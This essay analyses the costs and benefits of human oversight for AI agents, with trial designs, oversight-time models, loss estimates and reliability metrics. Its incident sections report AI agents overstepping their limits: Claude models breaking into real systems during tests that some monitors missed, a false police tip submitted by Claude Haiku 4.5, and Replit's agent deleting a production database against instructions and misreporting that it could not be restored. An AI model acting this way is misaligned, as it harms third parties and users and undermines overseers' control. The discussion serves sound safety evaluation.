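*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) built shared workspaces in which a person and an agent can both act at any time, and tested them with simulated users and 99 real users. The tasks were planning a trip, analysing a table of data and writing the related-work section of a research paper. Real users preferred the joint result to a fully autonomous agent's in 86% of trips, 74% of analyses and 66% of related-work sections. The users judged the results themselves, and people may favour work they helped to produce. The autonomous agent was also at a disadvantage because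 it had only the initial request, though a user's knowledge of what they want is a real contribution to the joint result. The win rates do not account for the time users spent.

Agents that collaborated with simulated users produced better work than agents working alone, but finished less often within 30 steps. A GPT-4o agent working alone delivered 87.3% of trip plans with an average quality of 0.591, while its best collaborative version delivered 73.5% with an average of 0.667. If undelivered plans count as zero, the autonomous agent scores 0.52 and the collaborative version 0.49. Real users completed every task, so the simulation understated how often people finish.

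*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) came closer to scoring several arrangements in one experiment. Forty-five programmers each did two tasks alone and two with an AI coding assistant, in a balanced order. They passed 18.9% of the tasks alone and 31.1% with the assistant, and the average time fell from 53 to 47 minutes, with each failure counted as an hour. The assistant running Claude Sonnet 4 without a person passed 0.67%. However, the study kept only tasks that AI systems almost always failed, which is the reverse of removing tasks that need a person. The result therefore shows that people can add a lot on these tasks, but not how common they are. The programmers could also use the assistant however they liked, so the experiment did not test an arrangement in which a person approves the assistant's steps.

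A smaller study, *HiLSVA* (2026), timed 12 people making scientific visualisations under three levels of autonomy. For the last task, participants could choose the level, and seven picked full autonomy while five kept more control.

### A trial that could score every arrangement

A trial of all four arrangements would give each task to a single call, a fixed workflow, an agent with step-by-step approval and an autonomous agent, all using the same base model. Each task would start from a real client's original request, including any unclear parts. A different person would handle the task in each arrangement, because someone who has already solved it cannot start afresh. Every participant would work in all four arrangements on different tasks. The organisers would randomise the assignment and order, and would fix the task list beforehand so that participants could not hold back tasks as developers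 did in METR's study.

The software would log human minutes in every arrangement, because even the autonomous agent needs someone to write its instructions and decide whether to accept the result. It would record waiting time separately, since a one-minute decision may sit in a queue for two hours. Graders would see only the finished work, with no indication of which arrangement produced it.

The trial would also have to check whether approvers were really reviewing the proposals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take and how often people edit or reject proposals, and planting faulty proposals to see who catches them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) randomly assigned people to different permission systems and found that those in the human-approval group accepted 40.3%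 of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

The number of tasks needed depends on the size of the gap, δ, and on the variance of the difference between two arrangements on the same task, σ². In the invented example from earlier, the agent led by $28 a task and an acceptable result was worth $200. Chance successes and failures alone give the difference a variance of about 11,500 square dollars. If human time has a standard deviation of 45 minutes, that adds about 2,000, and a 2% chance of a $400 error adds about 3,100. The total is roughly 16,700, or a standard deviation of $129. This assumes that the two results on a task are independent, which probably overstates the variance, because a hard task tends to be hard for both designs. The number of tasks is then

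n = (z₁ + z₂)² σ² / δ²

z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Dividing the usual 5% false-alarm rate among three comparisons, each between one bounded design and the agent, gives a z₁ of 2.39. These values give about 220 tasks. With 224, each of 112 people could do eight, two in each arrangement. Detecting a gap of $14 would take four times as many tasks.

Rare, costly errors are much harder to measure this way. If the 2% error cost $5,000 instead of $400, detecting a $28 gap would take about 6,700 tasks. Estimating the cost of such errors separately would be more practical.

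Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that a GPT-5 agent succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of tasks, but succeeded all ten times on only about 36%. New tasks are usually more useful than repeats for estimating the average gap, but repeating perhaps 40 tasks would show how much of the variation comes from luck. The autonomous agent's runs are easy to repeat, but each repeat of an approval run needs a new person.

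If each task takes an hour of human time with each bounded design and 15 minutes with the agent, the 224 tasks require 728 hours, or about $44,000 at $60 an hour. Two graders spending half an hour each on every result would add $54,000. Compute at $12 a run, about what Claude Opus 4.8 cost in SWE-Interact, would add $11,000. The total of about $109,000 excludes recruiting people and building and tuning the workflows. Automatic tests would save most of the grading cost where they are good enough to replace graders.

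The results would go out of date quickly. Luo and colleagues tested the models available in July 2025 and presented their results at a 2026 conference. They warn that tasks that need a person now may not need one later. On SWE-bench Pro, the best pass rate more than tripled in eight months, about as long as a trial like this might take to organise and run. Zhou and colleagues suggest testing widely with simulators and then checking a smaller set of tasks with people. The organisers could keep the tasks secret, rerun the autonomous agent whenever a new model appeared, and repeat the other arrangements, with people, on 50 tasks. With the variance assumed here, a trial of 50 tasks would reliably detect only a gap of about $59 or more.

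## The cost of human time, waiting and attention

In the earlier invented example, the bounded design lost by $28 a task because it took an hour of someone's time instead of 15 minutes. An evaluator has to know how the person spent that hour to find out whether a better harness could shorten it. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), a paper on software agents, suggests treating human attention as a budget, alongside money and risk. It lists clarification, review, debugging and approval among the activities that use up this budget.

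### The parts of oversight cost

Six categories of time are enough to compare designs. The first four are the time a person spends specifying the task (writing instructions and collecting files), approving or rejecting proposed steps, reviewing the finished result, and repairing its faults. The fifth is the time that person needs to resume other work after each request for a decision interrupts it. The sixth is the time the task waits for an answer. Waiting counts as delay in the net value formula, and the other five categories count as human hours.

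Suppose the bounded design in the example stops for approval 14 times. Each decision takes a minute, and the person needs another two and a half minutes to get back to what they were doing. The hour might then divide up like this:

| Minutes of human time | Approval design | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying the task | 5 | 5 |
| Approving steps | 14 | 0 |
| Recovering from interruptions | 35 | 0 |
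| Reviewing the result | 4 | 7 |
| Repairing it | 2 | 3 |
| **Total** | **60** | **15** |

The approver has less to check at the end because they have already seen the important steps. Interruptions take up over half the hour, and a developer can reduce them. If the harness collected the 14 requests into four batches, interruptions would take 10 minutes instead of 35, and the architectural cost would drop from $28 to $3 plus the cost of any extra waiting. Batching only works if the system has something else to do in the meantime. It can hold a refund and a confirmation letter for the same batch, but it has to stop if it needs the result of one action to choose the next.

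### Why a minute of approval can cost more than a minute's wage

At $60 an hour, a one-minute decision costs $1 in wages, and the interruption raises this to $3.50. A ten-minute wait for an answer, at the example's $2 an hour for delay, brings the total to about $3.80. On urgent work, the wait is the largest cost. If a shop loses $600 in sales an hour while its website is down, a ten-minute wait for permission to restart the server costs $100.

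Waits grow quickly as reviewers get busier. In the simplest queueing model, where requests arrive at random and review times vary at random, the average wait before a review starts is

W = S × ρ / (1 − ρ)

Here S is the average review time and ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy. If reviews take two minutes on average, the average wait is two minutes when the reviewer is busy half the time, 18 minutes at 90% and 38 minutes at 95%. Keeping reviewers fully occupied saves on wages but makes the wait for review longer.

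A reviewer's time is also worth more than the wage when it limits how much a team can produce. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 300 million recorded work events at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Assistants and agents both raised coding productivity, but firms' software output did not rise to match. With agents, code review became a bottleneck. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision. If each extra half-hour of review let a team release one more change worth $200, an hour of review would be worth $400, even if the reviewer earned $60 an hour. Giving agents more freedom while they write code would not remove this bottleneck, because review happens afterward.

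### How many systems one person can supervise

Robotics researchers met the same problem when they wanted one operator to run several robots. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define neglect time (NT) as how long a robot keeps working acceptably after its operator turns away. Interaction effort (IE) is, roughly, the time the operator needs to set it going again. Each robot therefore takes up a share IE / (IE + NT) of the operator's attention. Fan-out, the number of robots that one person can run at once, is the inverse of that share:

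FO = (IE + NT) / IE

An approval design that works for six minutes between requests and takes 3.5 minutes of its supervisor's time for each one has a fan-out of 9.5/3.5, or about 2.7. An agent that runs for 30 minutes and then needs ten minutes of review and repair has a fan-out of 40/10, or 4. The agent's neglect time is five times as long, but one person can supervise only about 1.5 times as many copies. If the supervisor's time costs $60 an hour, supervision costs about $22 per hour for each copy of the approval design and $15 for each copy of the agent.

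These figures are upper limits. Someone supervising four such agents would be busy all the time, and whenever two stopped at once, one would have to wait. Robotics researchers later added waiting and switching time to the formula. In practice, some robots have needed two or three operators each, while in other cases one operator has controlled 12 to 16 robots.

Olsen and Goodrich warn that a longer neglect time does not always save attention. A robot that took its orders in formal logic might run unattended for a long time, but writing the orders could take more effort than the robot saved. Slowing a robot down also lengthens its neglect time without getting more done. Similarly, an AI agent may run unattended for longer without saving attention if it needs a three-page brief, or takes 20 minutes over a job that another finishes in two. Trust also matters, because operators who distrust a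 robot step in before it needs help.

It is hard to observe when a supervisor is thinking about a robot, so Olsen and Goodrich suggest measuring fan-out directly. They would give the operator more robots than anyone could handle and count how many were working effectively at regular intervals. Interaction effort can then be calculated as IE = NT / (FO − 1), and Olsen and Wood also calculate it from measured fan-out in *Fan-out*. An evaluator could do the same with agents. If an average of four are working and each runs unattended for half an hour, each one takes ten minutes of attention per cycle, including thinking time that a record of clicks would miss.

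### A search assistant and an agent on matched tasks

Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, compared two Perplexity products. Search answers questions and leaves the user to act on the answers. Computer is an agent that plans and carries out whole tasks. People tend to give agents harder jobs, so the researchers looked for cases between February and May 2026 in which the same user sent both products almost the same opening query. They used 10,000 matched pairs, which came from 8,357 users according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. They kept only pairs in which Computer went beyond research, for instance by running code or writing a file.

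Computer did an average of 26 minutes of machine work per session, and Search did 33 seconds. The medians were 9 minutes for Computer and 14 seconds for Search. These figures measure how long the software ran, not how much it helped the user, since a slower agent would have run for longer. The estimates of total time are more useful. Yang and colleagues estimate that a matched task takes 269 minutes for a person with Search and 36 minutes for a person with Computer, a saving of 87% in time and 94% in cost. In programming, the estimated time fell from 596 minutes to 48.

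The researchers assumed the human times instead of observing them. For Search, they took the actions Computer had performed, assigned each type of action the time an experienced person would need to do it by hand, and added up the results. For Computer, they assumed ten minutes of human oversight, as lead author Yang explains in an essay also titled *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*. Adding the 26 minutes of machine work gives the total of 36 minutes.

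The study explains the saving with a simple cost model. Delegating to an agent has a higher fixed cost, f, because the user has to specify the whole job and check the outcome. But the cost per step, m, is lower because the software carries out the steps. A task with s steps costs f + ms, so the agent becomes cheaper when the number of steps exceeds

s* = (f_agent − f_search) / (m_search − m_agent)

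*The Agent Frontier*, an interactive version of the model, gives this form. The Daily Pac's *A New Study from Harvard and Perplexity* (2026) reports that the study estimated the cost per step at $0.16 with Computer and $2.05 with Search. If delegating a task costs $10 more than asking a question, s* is 10/1.89, or about 5.3, so the agent is cheaper for tasks of six or more steps.

The same model can include a design that stops for approval, and each approval raises its cost per step. At $3.50 per approval, approving every step would cost more than doing the work by hand. If the design's other costs matched Computer's, it would cost less per step than Search only when it stopped at fewer than 54% of steps.

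Yang and colleagues calculated that a person using Search would have to complete all the manual steps in under 20 minutes to match the total cost of using Computer. They also tested how wrong their assumptions could be before Computer lost its advantage. Computer remains cheaper on average even if the assumed manual times are 16 times too long, or if oversight takes 26 times the assumed ten minutes. It remains faster if the manual times are up to 7 times too long, or if oversight takes up to 24 times as long as assumed. In the fields with the narrowest margins, the limits for manual time and oversight are 8 and 12 times for cost, and 5 and 11 times for speed.

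Each of these limits changes only one assumption. If the manual times were four times too long and oversight took 40 minutes, a task would take 67 minutes with Search and 66 with Computer. The time saving would be almost gone, although Computer would still need less human labour.

Errors in both directions are plausible. The Daily Pac reports an average of 5.3 queries per Computer session, so ten minutes of oversight leaves less than two minutes to write each query, read the reply and check the work. The manual estimate counts what the agent did, including any steps that a person would have skipped. A second estimate avoids this problem by using a language model to estimate the manual time from the query alone, and the savings were similar, at 84% in time and 93% in cost. In 25 interviews, users reported working between 5 and 300 times faster, but they were recalling how long the work used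 to take.

Some users might never have spent four and a half hours on these tasks. In a separate sample, 23% of Computer queries included a kind of work that the same users had never attempted with Search. If a task would otherwise go undone, the gain is the value of the result minus the cost of using the agent. That gain may be much less than the value of 233 saved minutes.

Computer was also less autonomous than the comparison suggests. It paused for the user in 38% of sessions, compared with 0.8% for Search. Approval prompts appeared in 24.2% of Computer's sessions and open questions in 16.9%. If a user returned an hour after a prompt appeared, the task finished an hour later, but the time estimate omits that hour because it counts only machine time and an assumed ten minutes of oversight.

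The products differ in much more than who chooses the next step. Computer can run code, write files and operate a browser, and its model costs $4 to $10 per task, compared with about five cents for Search. PPC Land describes Search as the older, free product and Computer as the newer, paid one. The 269 minutes for Search are therefore the time for a person to do all the execution by hand, and an approval design with Computer's tools could take over much of that work. On the study's assumptions, a version of Computer that stopped 20 times for two minutes of approval would take 76 minutes, 40 more than the agent but 193 fewer than Search, so the time added by this change in architecture is far smaller than the study's saving.

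The evidence on quality is weaker. Yang and colleagues inferred dissatisfaction from the user's next message, for example when the user corrected the answer or repeated the question. They found it after 1.3% of Computer queries and 2.9% of Search queries, a rate 55% lower for Computer. But Search sessions were shorter, averaging 2.8 queries, so the expected number of dissatisfied messages per session was about 0.07 for Computer and 0.08 for Search, only 15% lower for Computer. PPC Land also points out that a user who accepts a polished but faulty result counts as satisfied.

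Perplexity supplied all the data and employed three of the four authors. The fourth, Jeremy Yang, was at Harvard when the paper came out, but a notice for a July talk, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (2026), lists him as a member of Perplexity's technical staff.

Independent research supports the claim that agents are fast, but not the assumption that people can check their work quickly. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that agents took 88.3% less time than people on tasks that both completed. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4 cost $2.39 per task, 90.4% less than human labour. This implies that human labour cost about $25 per task, so spending $22.50 on checking the agent's work would cancel the saving. PPC Land reports that the same study, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, found that using AI for automation could slow people's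 work by 17.7%, including the time they spent on verification.

### Trying the model, reviewing its work and redoing it

GDPval, OpenAI's comparison of models with professionals, includes measured review times. Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts took an average of 109 minutes to review a model's attempt at a task that would take 404 minutes to do. Suppose an expert tries the model once and does the whole task by hand if the model's version is not better than a human expert's. The expected time is

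E[T] = M + R + (1 − w)H

M is the model's running time, R is the review time, H is the time to do the task by hand, and w is the chance that the model's version is better. For GPT-5, M is about 4.5 minutes and w is 39%, which gives an expected time of 360 minutes. The expert therefore works 1.12 times as fast as without the model. If the expert keeps requesting new attempts until one is good enough, the expected time is (M + R)/w, or 291 minutes. The table gives the results for four models. A number below 1 means using the model was slower or more expensive than working without it.

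| Model | Win rate (w) | Speed, one try | Speed, repeated tries | Cost advantage, one try | Cost advantage, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08 | 1.28 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 | 1.39 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

A model saves time only if w is greater than (M + R)/H, which is about 28% for GPT-5. Above that threshold, another try is also worth the extra review, so repeated tries help GPT-5 and make GPT-4o even slower.

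Review time also limits how much faster better models can make an expert. If review still took 109 minutes, an instant model that won every time would make the expert only 3.7 times as fast. This is an example of the Amdahl's law limit that Gwern described.

The calculation probably overstates how much work needs redoing. Other experts rated only about 29% of GPT-5's losses as bad or catastrophic, and the most common rating was acceptable but subpar. If experts redid only 29% of the results that did not win, the average time would fall to about 185 minutes, or 2.2 times as fast as working alone. Patwardhan and colleagues add that users can improve their prompts between tries and get quicker at reviewing. However, the formula assumes that reviewers always recognise bad work and that every new attempt is as likely to succeed as the last, even on tasks that the model cannot do.

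Agents and bounded designs both need a final review. GDPval gives the cost of using AI at all, so a comparison of architectures has to add the cost of approvals along the way and any difference in how long the final review takes.

### Trials that timed developers

People can misjudge how much time AI saves them. In METR's first randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 developers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well. The tasks took two hours on average, and METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI use on each one. The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

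The follow-up began in August 2025 with 57 developers, who submitted over 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI cut task time by 18% for the ten returning developers, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

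METR thinks these estimates are too low because developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Others refused to take part, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made recruitment harder. One participant completed none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. Some developers also said the quality of their work differed between conditions, for example in how many tests they wrote, so tasks that took the same time would not always be done equally well.

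Both trials compared AI with no AI, so they don't measure how much a bounded design loses compared with an agent. The difference between their results doesn't measure this either, because although the use of agents such as Claude Code grew during 2025, the models also improved and METR recruited a different mix of developers. The trials do show why an evaluator should record human time instead of asking people to estimate it. In the first trial, people expected AI to save 24% of their time, but it slowed them down by 19%. An error that large could easily reverse the ranking of two designs.

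METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the problem of held-back tasks by giving every participant the same task, speeding up a program that fine-tunes a model. In this pilot, METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active human time. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Limiting active time separates human effort from agent running time, but an evaluator would also need the elapsed time to estimate the cost of delay. The same method could compare an approval design with an agent when both use the same model.

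### Oversight that loosens in stages

The right amount of oversight can change as people learn how reliable a system is. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes three stages of oversight. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and after that checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

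In Stanford's account, patients wait for a physician only in the first 250 cases, but physicians check each of the first 1,250. If each check takes two minutes at $150 an hour, it costs $5, so the first 1,250 checks cost $6,250, or about 63 cents per patient across 10,000 patients. Sampling a tenth of the remaining cases would add about 44 cents per patient, whereas checking every case would cost $5 per patient. The early checks are therefore much like a fixed cost, which falls per patient as the number of patients grows.

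The early checks also produce evidence about how often the software makes serious errors. If physicians find none in the first 250 cases, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1.2%. If they find none in 1,250 cases, that limit falls to about 0.24%. Neither limit is low enough to rule out an error that harms one patient in 10,000, so the case for loosening oversight also depends on limiting the software to renewals.

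*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) has a simple model of how much to review. Let r be the cost of reviewing an action, x the expected harm from leaving one unreviewed, and a the share left unreviewed. The model assumes that unreviewed errors lead to further errors, at a rate β, so the expected cost per action is

C(a) = (1 − a)r + ax(1 + βa)

When the expected harm x is less than the review cost r, the total cost is lowest if a share of (r − x)/(2βx), up to a maximum of 100%, is left unreviewed. With β at 1.5, that share is 78% if the expected harm is 30% of the review cost and 8% if it is 80%. If the expected harm exceeds the review cost, it is best to review everything.

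In the Doctronic pilot, β is close to zero because renewals for different patients mostly don't affect one another. The best policy under the model is then to review either everything or nothing, depending on whether x is larger than r. But this result depends on knowing x and on reviewers catching every error. Nobody knows x at the start of a pilot, and it can change later, so there is reason to review everything at first and to keep taking samples afterward.

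The first stage can last for months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in its first phase when Doctronic published results from its first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Each review costs $5, more than the $4 that patients pay for a renewal. Because physicians disagreed about once in every 11 reviews, finding each disagreement costs about $55. Checking every recommendation is therefore worthwhile only if the average disagreement prevents more than $55 of harm.

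## The cost of agents' errors and incidents

A $55 check is worthwhile only if it prevents enough harm, and harm is the hardest part of the net value formula to estimate. In the invented example, the agent's expected loss was $8 a task, from a 2% chance of an error that cost $400 on average. That average combines errors that someone catches with errors that nobody does. Let p be the chance that a system takes a harmful action during a task, v the chance that a person or program catches it in time, R the cost of reversing it, and S the damage if it goes uncaught. The expected loss is then

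L = p × [vR + (1 − v)S]

Suppose the agent sometimes pays the wrong supplier. Staff catch 80% of these payments and spend $50 reversing each one, while the other 20% cost $1,800 each. A wrong payment therefore costs $400 on average, which gives the $8 for L. If the agent made the same number of mistakes but staff caught only 60% of them, L would rise to $15 and the agent's lead over the bounded design would shrink from $28 to $21. If staff caught none, L would be $36 and the lead would disappear. When a system can do several kinds of harm, an evaluator calculates L for each kind and adds the results.

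The value of v depends on how quickly a safeguard works. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts had described the tests as offline simulations, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic then checked which of its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. New monitors that block actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably, and the ones in its Claude Code product would have blocked two of the three. Monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards missed one, because the reasoning led them to classify the target as simulated. These results may overstate how well the monitors work, since Anthropic already knew what it was looking for. Detecting an incident afterwards helps only if someone can still undo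 the damage.

### Equal accuracy, unequal losses

Two invented systems each handle 1,000 refund requests and get 950 right. Their 50 failures differ:

| Type of failure | Cost of each | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the case for a clerk to finish | $6 | 48 | 30 |
| Overpays one customer | $100 | 2 | 19 |
| Refunds every customer on a list | $20,000 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total loss** | | **$488** | **$22,080** |
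| **Loss per request** | | **$0.49** | **$22.08** |

Both systems score 95% for accuracy, but System B loses 45 times as much money. A short test would probably not show this. If System B makes the $20,000 mistake once in 1,000 requests on average, there is an 82% chance that it won't happen in a test of 200. The evaluator would then estimate a loss of about $2 per request, when the true average is $22. If the mistake happened once, the estimate would be about $102.

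As in the Utah pilot, a test that finds no errors does not rule out rare ones. If 200 test requests produce no $20,000 mistakes, the expected loss from such mistakes could still be as high as about $300 per request, at 95% confidence. Estimating an error rate of one in a thousand to within about 20% requires seeing roughly 25 errors, which takes about 25,000 requests.

The size of the losses can be as hard to estimate as their frequency. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes agents' failures as often heavy-tailed: most are harmless, but a few are catastrophic. Suppose every loss is at least $100, and the share of losses above x dollars is (100/x)^α. The average loss is then 100α/(α − 1), which is $300 if α is 1.5 and $1,100 if α is 1.1. Among 50 recorded losses, an evaluator would expect about two above $1,000 if α is 1.5 and about four if α is 1.1. Chance could easily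 produce that difference, even though the average losses in the two cases differ almost fourfold.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) similarly measures safety as the chance that an agent breaks a rule multiplied by the average severity of the violations. It leaves this score out of its overall reliability measure because averaging could hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%.

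Their severity scale still hides some of the difference. It gives a minor violation 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a serious one 1, and the safety score is one minus the risk. An agent that commits minor violations in 4% of tasks therefore gets the same score, 0.99, as one that commits serious violations in 1%. If a minor violation costs $10 and a serious one $10,000, the first agent loses an average of $0.40 per task and the second loses $100.

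The Princeton team applied the measure to customer-service conversations from tau-bench and used a language model to judge violations. Recent models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. But each agent attempted only 26 tasks, five times each, so an agent with no serious violations in all 130 conversations could still have a true rate of about 2%.

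### Success on every run

Average accuracy also doesn't show whether a system fails on the same tasks each time. To measure this, evaluators can run each task k times and report pass@k, the share of tasks on which at least one run succeeds, and pass^k, the share on which every run succeeds.

Suppose an erratic system has an 80% chance of success on every task, while a steady one always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest. Both are 80% accurate. Over five runs, the erratic system succeeds at least once on 99.97% of tasks but every time on only 33%. For the steady system, both figures are 80%.

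Pass@k is useful to a developer who can check answers and discard the bad ones, but it is misleading when a failed attempt does damage. If each attempt has a 2% chance of causing harm, five attempts have a 9.6% chance of causing harm at least once. A system that fails consistently on the same tasks is also easier to use safely, because its user can learn which tasks those are and give them to a person.

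An evaluator with more than k runs can use all of them to estimate pass^k. For each task, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k successful runs divided by the number of ways to choose any k runs. A task that succeeds in seven of ten runs gets 35/120, or 29%, for k = 3.

The GPT-5 desktop agent described earlier, which Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested in April 2026, had a pass@10 of about 78% and a pass^10 of about 36%. Its results therefore varied from run to run on about 42% of tasks. The researchers also tested three models over three runs:

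| Model | Average success | Success in all three runs | All three, if every task were equally hard | All three, with clearer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 19.1% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 34.6% | 67.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 13.1% | 38.2% |

The models succeeded three times in a row far more often than they would have if every task were equally hard, so their failures were concentrated on particular tasks. Clearer instructions helped all three models. However, the researchers could see the grading scripts when they wrote those instructions, and a real client might not know which details matter.

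A fixed plan doesn't always make an agent more reliable. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had three smaller models write a plan for each task once and reuse it on every run. They also removed the randomness in the models' choice of words. The share of tasks completed three times out of three rose from 12.5% to 18.8% for one model and from 15.2% to 16.9% for another, but fell from 22.2% to 21.9% for the third. The models still chose each click, so the experiment doesn't show how reliable a coded workflow would be. The researchers expect coded workflows to be very reliable when nothing changes but to risk failing catastrophically when something does. Agents also had some trouble with change, as cosmetic differences on the screen lowered Claude's rate of three successes out of three from 61.2% to 55.7%.

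Rabanser and colleagues looked for a trend in reliability across 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026. For a task with success rate p, they calculate consistency as (2p − 1)². A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Over the 24 months, the models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, possibly because large models have more ways to approach a task. The tests used one harness per benchmark, so another harness might give different results.

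### A false police tip and a deleted database

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, and getting around restrictions on data and browsing. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

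In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July 2026, it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a tip claiming to recall someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), the instructions prohibited destructive submissions but did not rule out submitting forms.

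The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) dates Anthropic's discovery of the tip to 28 September, and CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October. By those dates, Anthropic took 72 days to detect the tip and nine more to report it. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

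Some of the resulting costs can be priced, such as the staff time spent finding the record and investigating the test. Anthropic also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which may have cost more than everything else, but it has published no figure. The direct loss to the police was small because a spam filter happened to catch the tip. An estimate of expected loss also has to include the tips that a filter would miss. If a filter stopped 90% of false tips, and a detective earning $60 an hour spent five hours on each of the rest, the average false tip would cost $30 in wages. The distress to a victim's family, or a real lead that goes cold while detectives pursue a false one, is much harder to price.

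Those losses would also fall on people who never chose to use the model. Zellinger and Thomson price an error by what its user would pay to avoid it, so their method would leave out most of the harm in this case. To estimate the cost to society, an evaluator has to add third parties' losses separately.

The difficulty of undoing an error mattered more in July 2025, when Replit's coding agent deleted a live production database despite instructions forbidding it. Jason Lemkin, the investor using the agent, said that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and that the agent had told him he could not restore it. He restored it anyway, so the direct loss was mainly his time. Without a working backup, he could have lost the whole database.

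Only part of the cost of either incident should be attributed to autonomy. In both cases, the limits were written in the prompt, but the harness left the harmful action available. Replit could have denied the agent permission to delete live data, and Anthropic could have blocked form submissions, while still letting the model choose its other steps. A comparison of architectures should therefore give each design equally careful permissions, just as it gives each the same tools.

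### The missing denominator

Neither incident shows how often agents cause such harm, because the published accounts do not give the number of comparable runs in which nothing went wrong. One false tip would be a rate of 0.1% if Anthropic's test had covered 1,000 pages, but 0.00001% if it had covered ten million. A list of incidents also grows as people use agents more, even if agents are becoming safer.

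Anthropic's assessment of the cybersecurity incidents is a rare case with published totals, and the incident rate depends heavily on which runs are counted. In July 2026, the company reported three incidents, comprising six runs, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests that might have had internet access. That is about four runs per 100,000. It later found a fourth incident, which the search had missed, and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and other kinds of tests. It found nothing else as severe. Seven runs in 481 million is about 1.5 per 100 million, nearly 3,000 times lower than the first rate.

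The right denominator is the number of runs in which the harm could have occurred. It probably excludes most of the 481 million runs, since a first scan flagged only 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access. The 141,000 are closer, but they involved models that were instructed to attack a target and lacked the safeguards of released products. Neither rate applies to a company that uses an agent to process refunds.

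Incident counts are usually too low as well. The false tip went unnoticed for more than two months, and Lemkin's case became known because he wrote about it publicly. Ordinary mistakes by clerks and workflows attract even less attention. An incident list could therefore make agents look dangerous simply because nobody records the wrong refunds that people approve.

### Losses in bounded designs

A system that takes no actions can still cause harm when people follow its advice. Rabanser and colleagues cite a New York City government chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. They also mention that OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, made a purchase without getting the user's confirmation. A confirmation step offers little protection unless the harness enforces it.

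Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works on its own, because an assistant's user reviews the output before it takes effect. That argument depends on how many errors the user catches. People often accept a computer's suggestion even when they would have judged correctly without it, a tendency known as automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assessed breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong, and very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

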